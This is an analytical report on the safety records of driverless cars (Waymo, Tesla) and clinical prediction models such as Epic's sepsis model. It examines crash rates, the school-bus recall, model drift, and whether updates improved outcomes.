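A safety case can use evidence that mileage cannot supply, such as an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails. But it also depends partly on trust in the process that produced the release, and that trust needs a track record too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after fifty sound releases in a row, there is still about a 2 percent chance that the next one is unsound.

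Simulation is most useful for comparing releases, because engineers can run both through identical situations. Suppose they test two releases on 1,000 difficult scenarios, and the new release handles 30 that the old one failed but fails 15 that the old one handled. This is reasonable evidence of improvement on those scenarios, and it takes perhaps a day of computing. Engineers can also examine the 15 regressions before anyone rides in a car running the new release.

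Simulation can also provide early evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the human mistakes that now cause fatal crashes, but human crashes include no examples of mistakes that only the software would make.

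Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers have to add separate protection to reach the overall target. A hospital does something similar if nurses keep checking patients whom the sepsis model has scored as low risk.

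A company with little evidence about a release can also limit how many people depend on it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator expands in stages, using safe driving in each stage to support a prediction about the next. Expanding in stages limits the damage from common faults, but the early stages will usually be too short to reveal rare ones.

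## The record of driverless and driver-assistance vehicles

Waymo is the only driverless-car company that regularly publishes detailed mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. The evidence that they have improved with use is much weaker. The public data on Tesla are not enough to determine whether its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers or whether they have improved with use.

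### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. Random variation could plausibly change a count of 182 by about 15 percent in either direction, which is small compared with that difference.

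The gap is wider for the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58. The estimate is less precise because there were so few of these crashes, but the true reduction is unlikely to be below 85 percent.

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers also depends on the type of crash. At junctions, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes the figures are 169 and 88, so these now make up almost half of Waymo's total. In most of them, someone probably drove into the taxi. In the smaller set of crashes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied, the other vehicle did the hitting in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. A car can do little about the driver behind it, but engineers could check whether it brakes more abruptly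 than that driver expects.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. Police record crashes of human-driven vehicles the same way, so the comparison is fair. But neither count includes the injury if a cyclist swerves around a badly placed taxi and falls.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues took mileage figures from Waymo but counted the crashes and calculated the human benchmark themselves. They began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, and two more because the accounts were incomplete.

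The researchers sorted the remaining 736 written accounts by whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. The answer was always yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577.

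Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes labeled "yes" or "maybe", and 64 of those happened with no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent).

The coding is subjective, but the result does not depend on fine judgments. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Counting only the 25 driverless crashes they were sure about would have given a reduction of 88 percent. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected about 140 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor. The companies' reports also mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" cases and only 16 percent of the "no" cases, which suggests that the coding reflected real differences between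 the incidents.

The results for individual cities vary much more. This table lists them alongside Waymo's own figures, which cover a longer period and count only injury crashes.

| Area | Waymo's figures: injury crashes per million miles, through June 2026 (Waymo / people) | IIHS: police-reportable crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 (Waymo / people) | Waymo crashes in the IIHS count |
|---|---|---|---|
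| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% lower) | 1.10 / 4.63 (76% lower) | 31 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) | 1.56 / 2.40 (35% lower) | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% lower) | 1.16 / 4.01 (71% lower) | 6 |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (84% lower) | 3.60 / 3.48 (3% higher) | 2 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 (87% lower) | Not studied | – |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 (82% lower) | 1.28 / 4.06 (68% lower) | 64 |

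The Austin result shows almost nothing, because Waymo had only 2 crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, but allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 4 to 58 percent. In Waymo's longer record, its crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 between cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The size of Waymo's advantage in a given city therefore depends more on how researchers measure human drivers there than on how its taxis perform.

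Two features of the IIHS data favour Waymo. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and only 6 of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. Empty cars explain part of the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes but have much less effect on the 68 percent figure, which includes crashes that hurt nobody. Waymo's crashes also happened on slower roads, with nearly half on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

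Crashes with cyclists were a possible exception to the good results. Waymo's cars had three that were police-reportable, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record has since shown 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

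IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale" these cars are safer than human drivers. His conclusion applies only to Waymo. Cruise, which has since closed, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data, 38 of them in 2023, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage for Cruise. A company with a poor crash rate has less reason to publish its mileage, so the one good record available probably makes driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

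### Whether Waymo's crash rate has fallen

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers at several points, including 7.1, 56.7, 170.7, 220 and 271.3 million miles. These results do not form a learning curve.

At 7.1 million miles, the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below the human rate, but this is not directly comparable with the current 82 percent, which is for injury crashes. The first version of the paper on the 7.1 million miles gave a reduction in injury crashes of 85 percent, and the journal version gave 80 percent. That revision changed the result more than the next 264 million miles did. At 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists and 96 percent fewer at junctions. The figures are now 93, 86 and 96 percent.

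Waymo compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with city-wide human crash rates, but by 56.7 million miles it was weighting those rates by where its taxis drove. The mix of cities also changed. Phoenix accounted for 71 percent of Waymo's driverless miles in 2023 and 52 percent in 2024, but only 34 percent of the cumulative total by June 2026. Because each total includes all earlier miles, a recent change in performance has only a small effect on the overall results.

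The IIHS data are better for this purpose because the researchers coded every year in the same way. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a ratio of 0.67. But the 2023 figure rests on 16 crashes and the 2024 figure on 47. The usual approximate 95 percent interval for a ratio of two rates is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/16 + 1/47)) = 0.67 × e^(±0.57)

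which runs from 0.38 to 1.18. The true rate could have fallen by more than half, stayed the same or risen slightly.

| Crashes per million miles | 2023 | 2024 | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.75 (16 crashes) | 1.18 (47) | 0.67 | 0.38 to 1.18 |
| Phoenix only | 1.53 (10) | 0.96 (20) | 0.62 | 0.29 to 1.33 |
| San Francisco only | 2.44 (6) | 1.41 (19) | 0.58 | 0.23 to 1.44 |
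| Injury crashes, all cities | 0.66 (6) | 0.20 (8) | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.88 |

The crash rate fell more within Phoenix and within San Francisco than it did overall, because Waymo was moving into San Francisco, where its crash rate was higher. Combining the two cities while adjusting for this change in mix gives a ratio of about 0.60, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.09. This is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement, but it is still consistent with no improvement.

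Injury crashes fell the most, and the interval for that drop does not include zero change. But the approximation used for the interval is poor for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives about a 6 percent probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. Another seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity, and classifying a few of them could change the result.

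Comparing each year's rate with that of human drivers would make the trend less reliable. In Phoenix, the human crash rate appears to have jumped from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles in 2024. The number of crashes fell slightly, but the official estimate of miles driven dropped by almost a fifth, which Teoh and colleagues think may be an error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in Phoenix would have grown that year even if its own crash rate had stayed the same.

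Another approach is to count every incident the companies report, which gives a much larger sample. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable. IIHS counted about 7.4 driverless incidents per million miles in Waymo's reports from 2021 to 2024. Jang's figure for four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 is 5.59. That is about 25 percent lower, but the new rule could account for the entire difference, since most of the earlier incidents were too minor for a person to report.

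Airbag crashes largely avoid this problem because companies have had to report them throughout, and they give the most encouraging comparison. An older figure on Waymo's safety page is 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. By June 2026 the total was 79 in 271.3 million miles, so 45 happened in the 200.2 million miles in between. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.22 per million miles, a ratio of 0.47 with an interval from 0.30 to 0.73. Easier streets do not seem to explain the fall, since the human benchmark barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.61.

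This is good evidence of improvement only if Waymo counted both totals by the same rules. It has revised its methods over the years and now leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If nine of the 34 early crashes would not count today, the ratio rises to 0.77 and the interval again includes 1, which would mean no change.

Teoh and colleagues describe their result as a sign that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as it develops the technology and expands. Keeping the crash rate low while moving into cities that are harder to drive in is an achievement, and the data are also consistent with a real improvement. But a fall in the crash rate would not show that experience on the road had caused it, because Waymo also changed its sensors, simulator and training methods over the same period.

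### The school-bus repair

Waymo's response to the school-bus fault was one attempt to learn from experience on the road. As the first section described, a release dated 20 August 2025 made some taxis drive on past stopped school buses, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The record since then suggests that the fix addressed one of several causes.

People outside Waymo were watching its taxis from early on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening an investigation on 17 October. A Waymo taxi in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus in September. In Austin, the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses the year before, according to School Transportation News, and could therefore count violations without Waymo's help.

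FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 violations caught on camera in the district between 19 August and 14 November. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest on 25 September. Even if all 12 came from Austin, that leaves seven violations in the district that Waymo did not attribute to the new release.

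Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses an average of 1.5 times a week, according to Austin ISD's letter of complaint, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*. The five violations after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November all happened by 14 November, before every car had the fix. By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, the district's police had counted 20 citations, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*.

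Waymo announced on 5 December that it would recall the software. It refused to suspend service in school districts and said it believed its recent fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the updated software.

The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo recorded the district's buses that month, apparently to help its cars recognise them. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses. Staged tests give accurate labels, because everyone present knows whether the stop arm is out. But they cover only a few buses, in situations the organisers have thought of.

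More violations followed in January, including one that better recognition of buses might not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The taxi then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

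The software had stopped the car correctly, and a human error then set it moving. Waymo's engineers still share responsibility, since they designed a car that would act on one human assistant's answer while the bus was flashing red lights. Retraining the model on more pictures of buses would not necessarily change that behavior. A repair might have to change when the car asks for help, what the assistant sees, or what the car does when the answer conflicts with what its cameras show.

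Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. A human benchmark for passing school buses might therefore be easy to beat, but beating it would not make the behaviour acceptable.

"The Waymos were not learning," Pickford, an official of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune, adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket. The complaint about the fault was fair, but the comparison was not quite fair. The whole fleet runs the same software, so a violation by any car looks like a repeat offence, whereas thousands of human drivers can each offend once. A fair comparison would need to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered.

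The NTSB opened its inquiry on 23 January 2026, when Austin's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. The board's preliminary report in March did not determine a probable cause.

NHTSA has also not finished reviewing the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports its finding that most of the incidents came after the fix. That is hard to reconcile with Austin's public count, in which 19 of the first 23 came before. NHTSA must have left out many of the early violations or know of later ones that are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator is keeping the total confidential.

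Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the earlier Austin rate of 1.5 a week, about 20 weeks of school would have produced about 30 citations, so luck could not explain a clean record. If Waymo's statement is right, its cars either behave better around school buses or meet fewer of them. But the statement covers only citations, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one. On the most favourable reading, Waymo needed about six months and more than one attempt to get its cars to stop for school buses.

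### Later recalls

The flooded-road recall of 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA. Unlike the school-bus fault, which came from a new release, this one had apparently been present for four years. More driving eventually exposed it, as expected from the argument for learning in the field, but updates during those years had not removed it.

In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid such zones.

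The number of recalls can grow because the cars are driving more. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. That much more driving would reveal faults too rare to show up in 2024, even if the software were no worse. Recalls help identify faults, but a crash rate is still needed to tell whether the cars are getting worse.

### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

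The crash record of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) reflects the performance of both the software and the driver supervising it. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous, that drivers' attention can fade, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Better software can therefore lead to more crashes. For example, if the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and drivers fail to correct 1 percent of them, the result is one crash per million miles. If a new release halves the mistakes to 50, but drivers relax and miss 3 percent, the rate rises to 1.5 crashes per million miles.

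Tesla's figures work out to 0.19 major collisions per million miles with the software in use and 1.52 for the average US driver, an apparent reduction of 88 percent. This is not comparable with Waymo's 82 percent and does not show that Tesla's software is safer, because Tesla counts a different kind of crash and has a person ready to intervene. Tesla also uses a national average, which Waymo advises against for its own cars because crash rates vary widely from place to place. Drivers choose when to switch Tesla's software on, and they may drive themselves when conditions are difficult.

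Reporting miles between crashes also makes progress hard to judge, because equal increases can prevent very different numbers of crashes. Going from 1 million to 2 million miles per crash prevents 15 crashes in every 30 million miles, while going from 5 million to 6 million prevents only one.

A change in the mix of roads can hide the effect of a software update or be mistaken for one. Suppose a system has 0.1 major collisions per million miles on freeways and 0.3 in cities. If city driving grows from 20 to 60 percent of miles, the overall rate rises from 0.14 to 0.22 with no change in the software. Even if an update cuts both rates by 20 percent during that shift, the overall rate still rises to about 0.18. A worse overall rate during a period of growing city use would therefore not show whether Tesla's updates had failed. Determining that would require separate rates for each kind of road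 and each release.

Tesla's robotaxis are a closer match for Waymo's, but little data about them is available. Axios, citing federal data, reports at least 14 crashes in Austin since summer 2025. Dividing 14 by the 380,000 unsupervised miles that Tesla reported in July 2026 would not give a meaningful crash rate, because the two figures cover different periods and some of the 14 cars may have had a Tesla employee on board.

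Waymo's crash rate still allows a rough comparison. Its cars had 5.59 reported crashes per million miles in the period Jang studied, under the same reporting threshold. At that rate, 14 crashes correspond to about 2.5 million miles. If Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had driven less than that, they had more reported crashes per mile than Waymo's cars, although the crashes may have been minor. Tesla could show whether they did by publishing its monthly mileage, with and without an employee in the car.

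## The record of clinical AI

Researchers have good evidence that when the maker of one widely used clinical model replaced it, the new version performed better, and that several other models became less accurate when nobody updated them. They have very little evidence that updating a model reduced errors by the doctors and nurses who relied on it, or saved lives.

The best-documented case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

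### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

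The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mainly from different definitions of sepsis and of when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and left out scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

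By the Michigan definition, the model had been weak from the start. Drift does not explain the weakness, because the test began in the year of the model's release. Hospitals had used the model for up to three years before the results appeared.

A later Michigan study suggested that the model partly detected doctors' suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes tests on about 77,000 hospitalised adults. When the researchers counted scores from every stage of a patient's stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. But many of those scores came after staff had begun to investigate or treat the infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Michigan study's baseline AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance,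 for scores from before treatment began, when a warning would have been most useful.

Its accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and reported an average AUROC of 0.65, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. The two sites with the most sepsis, about 12 percent of admissions, had the lowest values.

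*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in the coronavirus pandemic, a large drift in the mix of patients caused a sepsis model to produce 43 percent more alerts, and staff temporarily disabled it.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began developing a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, a few months before the critical Michigan study came out. The new version, released in 2022, replaced a simple regression formula with a large set of decision trees, adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and let each hospital system train the model on its own past patients.

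The best comparison of the two versions is Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version had the higher AUROC at every site.

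With the alert threshold set so that each version caught 60 percent of cases, the old version gave 6 to 13 false alarms for every correct one, depending on the site, and the new version gave 3 to 7. The new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

Two features of the study favour the new version. Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3, the definition the researchers used to score both versions, but trained the old one on a different definition. The new version's alerts could also affect the labels. A patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts staff to do both can be scored as correct as a result. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect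 was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89, and they saw no decline over those months. The AUROC did not change when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

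The model's measured performance depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same visits and the same model scores, there were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, with an AUROC of 0.89; 2,366 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, with an AUROC of 0.94; and 3,881 under the one used for national surveillance, with an AUROC of 0.85.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training at three Boston-area hospitals, also silently. The table compares the results.

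| Study | Version | Hospitalisations or visits | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% (catching 33% of cases) |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | First | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% (catching 60%) |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, locally trained | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% (catching 60%) |
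| Dutta and colleagues | Second, locally trained | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% (catching 60%) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not locally trained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% (catching 62%) |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, but learning in the field may have contributed little to the improvement. Even without local training, it achieved an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the locally trained copies. This suggests that much of the gain came from the new design and the better definition of sepsis, though the evidence is weak because the hospitals and methods differed. Local training used ordinary patient records, which a hospital has whether or not it ran the first version.

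The improvement has also been slow to reach patients. In August 2025, about three years after the release, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Models that nobody updated

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built the seven kidney-injury models mentioned earlier from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but *calibration*, the match between predicted and observed risk, got worse in all seven models, which increasingly overestimated risk.

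The models overestimated risk mainly because kidney injuries became less common, falling from 7.7 to 6.2 percent of admissions. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

A similar problem affected EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died.

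An outdated model like this can make the surgeons judged against it look better than they are. By 2011, a surgeon with average results would have appeared to prevent 63 percent of the deaths EuroSCORE predicted. A hospital that used EuroSCORE as its benchmark could have missed a surgeon whose patients died twice as often as average.

These studies are old, and the kidney models were built for research. The largest recent study of a model in service is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which covers more than 7 million veterans. The VA trained the model on 2016 data and began using it in January 2019 to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The researchers recalculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to the patients over the following months.

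The VA often treats patients whose scores are in the top 10 percent as high-risk. Of those patients, 18.3 percent were hospitalized or died in the first year studied, compared with 14.3 percent in the last, which meant about 18,300 more false positives. Nearly all of the drop coincided with the pandemic. AUROC was stable, but predicted risks no longer matched observed risks for the highest-risk patients.

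Most of that fall happened because the share of patients who went into hospital or died dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, while the VA still flagged a tenth of all patients. The model identified these patients almost as well as before. The high-risk group included 48.4 percent of them in the first year and 47.8 percent in the last. If that figure had stayed at 48.4 percent, the share of correct flags would still have fallen to 14.4 percent.

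Recalibration would not solve this, because it adjusts the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients, so the same tenth would still be at the top. The VA would have to flag fewer patients or retrain the model to rank them better.

The false positives also affected a measure of the quality of care. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which barely changed between 2018 and 2020, from 2.9 to 2.8 percent. But the proportion of false positives among those who had a visit rose from 61 to 69 percent, so the measure did not reveal a change in the group it described.

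Few other recent studies follow a model in service for a year or more. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, two of the four health systems collected data for over a year, but the study reports a single result for each system's whole period, which would not show a decline during that time.

### Updated and unchanged models

Davis, Dorn and colleagues compared updated and unchanged models over ten years, using 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals. They built models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, based on a risk calculator that American surgeons use. Each model began with data from 2013. Monitoring software then tracked the calibration of one copy of each model and adjusted its predictions when they drifted. It updated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

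All three original models drifted on several measures. Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the differences between groups of patients. When a gap between men and women or between Black and white patients had begun to change, updating sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. A maker that checks only average performance after an update could therefore make care less fair without knowing it.

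More frequent updates are not always better. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes another study by Davis's group, of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure. Over six years, the researchers retrained one copy of the model once and recalibrated it twice, when monitoring showed a need. Over that period, this copy was better calibrated than both the unchanged original and a copy retrained every year.

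In the simulation of children's emergency admissions described earlier, weekly retraining did narrow the average gap between predicted and observed risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a gap of 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points without any retraining.

These results support the premise that updates can do more good than harm, at least for calibration. But like the earlier simulations, they come from replaying old records. The comparison of Epic's two versions took place in working hospitals but measured the accuracy of the alerts, not whether patients did better.

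### Effects on patients

Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts help patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system. That result covers many different systems and compares having alerts with not having them, so it is not evidence that a newer version of an alert saves more lives than an older one.

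Even the first version of Epic's model may have helped in some places. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, a Healthcare IT News interview with an Epic executive, reported that a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had linked the model's warnings to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The study assigned patients randomly. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses, so the people who responded may have mattered as much as the model.

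Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model may have improved patients' outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44 percent after alerts began. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded milder cases.

Suppose a hospital records 500 sepsis patients a year, 100 of whom die (20 percent). After sepsis alerts begin, staff also record 250 patients with milder cases, 10 of whom die, as they would have without the alerts. The recorded death rate falls to 14.7 percent (110 of 750), even though the alerts haven't saved anyone.

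Direct evidence on updates is even scarcer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review, concludes that little evidence or guidance exists on how best to update clinical models in use. The comparison described earlier, between the two versions of Fibresolve, was inconclusive and used old records.

Most of the published evidence on tools built on language models concerns whether their answers change. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave radiology exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, and repeated them some months later. Its answers differed 25.5 percent of the time. Some of those changes may have been random, since a language model's answer to the same question can vary even within a day. The test also used exam questions, which are a poor substitute for patients.

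Epic's customers are switching versions at different times, so a group of them could test the new version directly by agreeing to switch in a random order and comparing deaths from sepsis under each version. Suppose 14 percent of sepsis patients die with the old version and the new one would reduce that by a twentieth, to 13.3 percent. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 38,000 sepsis patients on each version, and more if hospitals differ a lot from one another. Mass General Brigham alone would need about six years to see that many, but ten systems of its size would need well under a year.

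Recalls and adverse event reports cannot fill this gap, because they rarely capture a gradual decline in performance. A device may have no recalls because it is reliable or because its maker isn't checking. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9 percent of the AI health care tools registered with the FDA.

### Why better alerts may not mean fewer errors

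An alert can prevent an error only if staff would otherwise have missed the case, the alert comes early enough, and someone acts on it. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first Epic model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. Only the other 183, or 7 percent of all sepsis patients, could have benefited from the alert.

Suppose staff recognise 80 of 100 patients with sepsis in time without help. An old model flags 40 of the 100, including 5 of the 20 that staff would miss. A new one flags 60, including 8 of those 20. If staff act on half of the alerts for patients they would otherwise miss, they miss 17.5 patients with the old model and 16 with the new one, a reduction of only 1.5 even though the new model flags 20 more. If staff have grown tired of false alarms and act on only 30 percent of these alerts from the new model, they miss 17.6, slightly more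 than with the old model.

False alarms are still common with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Most studies count each hospital stay once, using the patient's highest score, but nurses have to deal with alerts as they come. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. By that measure the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

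Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to spare staff, but this can hide an important one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed the correct warnings that would have followed.

A hospital can also lose the benefit of a better model by choosing the wrong alert threshold. To catch 60 percent of cases, the second version needed a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more patients.

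Some cases develop too quickly for the model to help. The second version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and in Michigan 30 percent of sepsis cases began in that hour with no blood count available. At Emory, where most cases began in the emergency department, the typical correct alert came 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 1.4 hours before staff showed signs of suspecting it. That could be enough time to start antibiotics if a nurse sees the alert at once, but not if the nurse has to check two dozen false alerts first.

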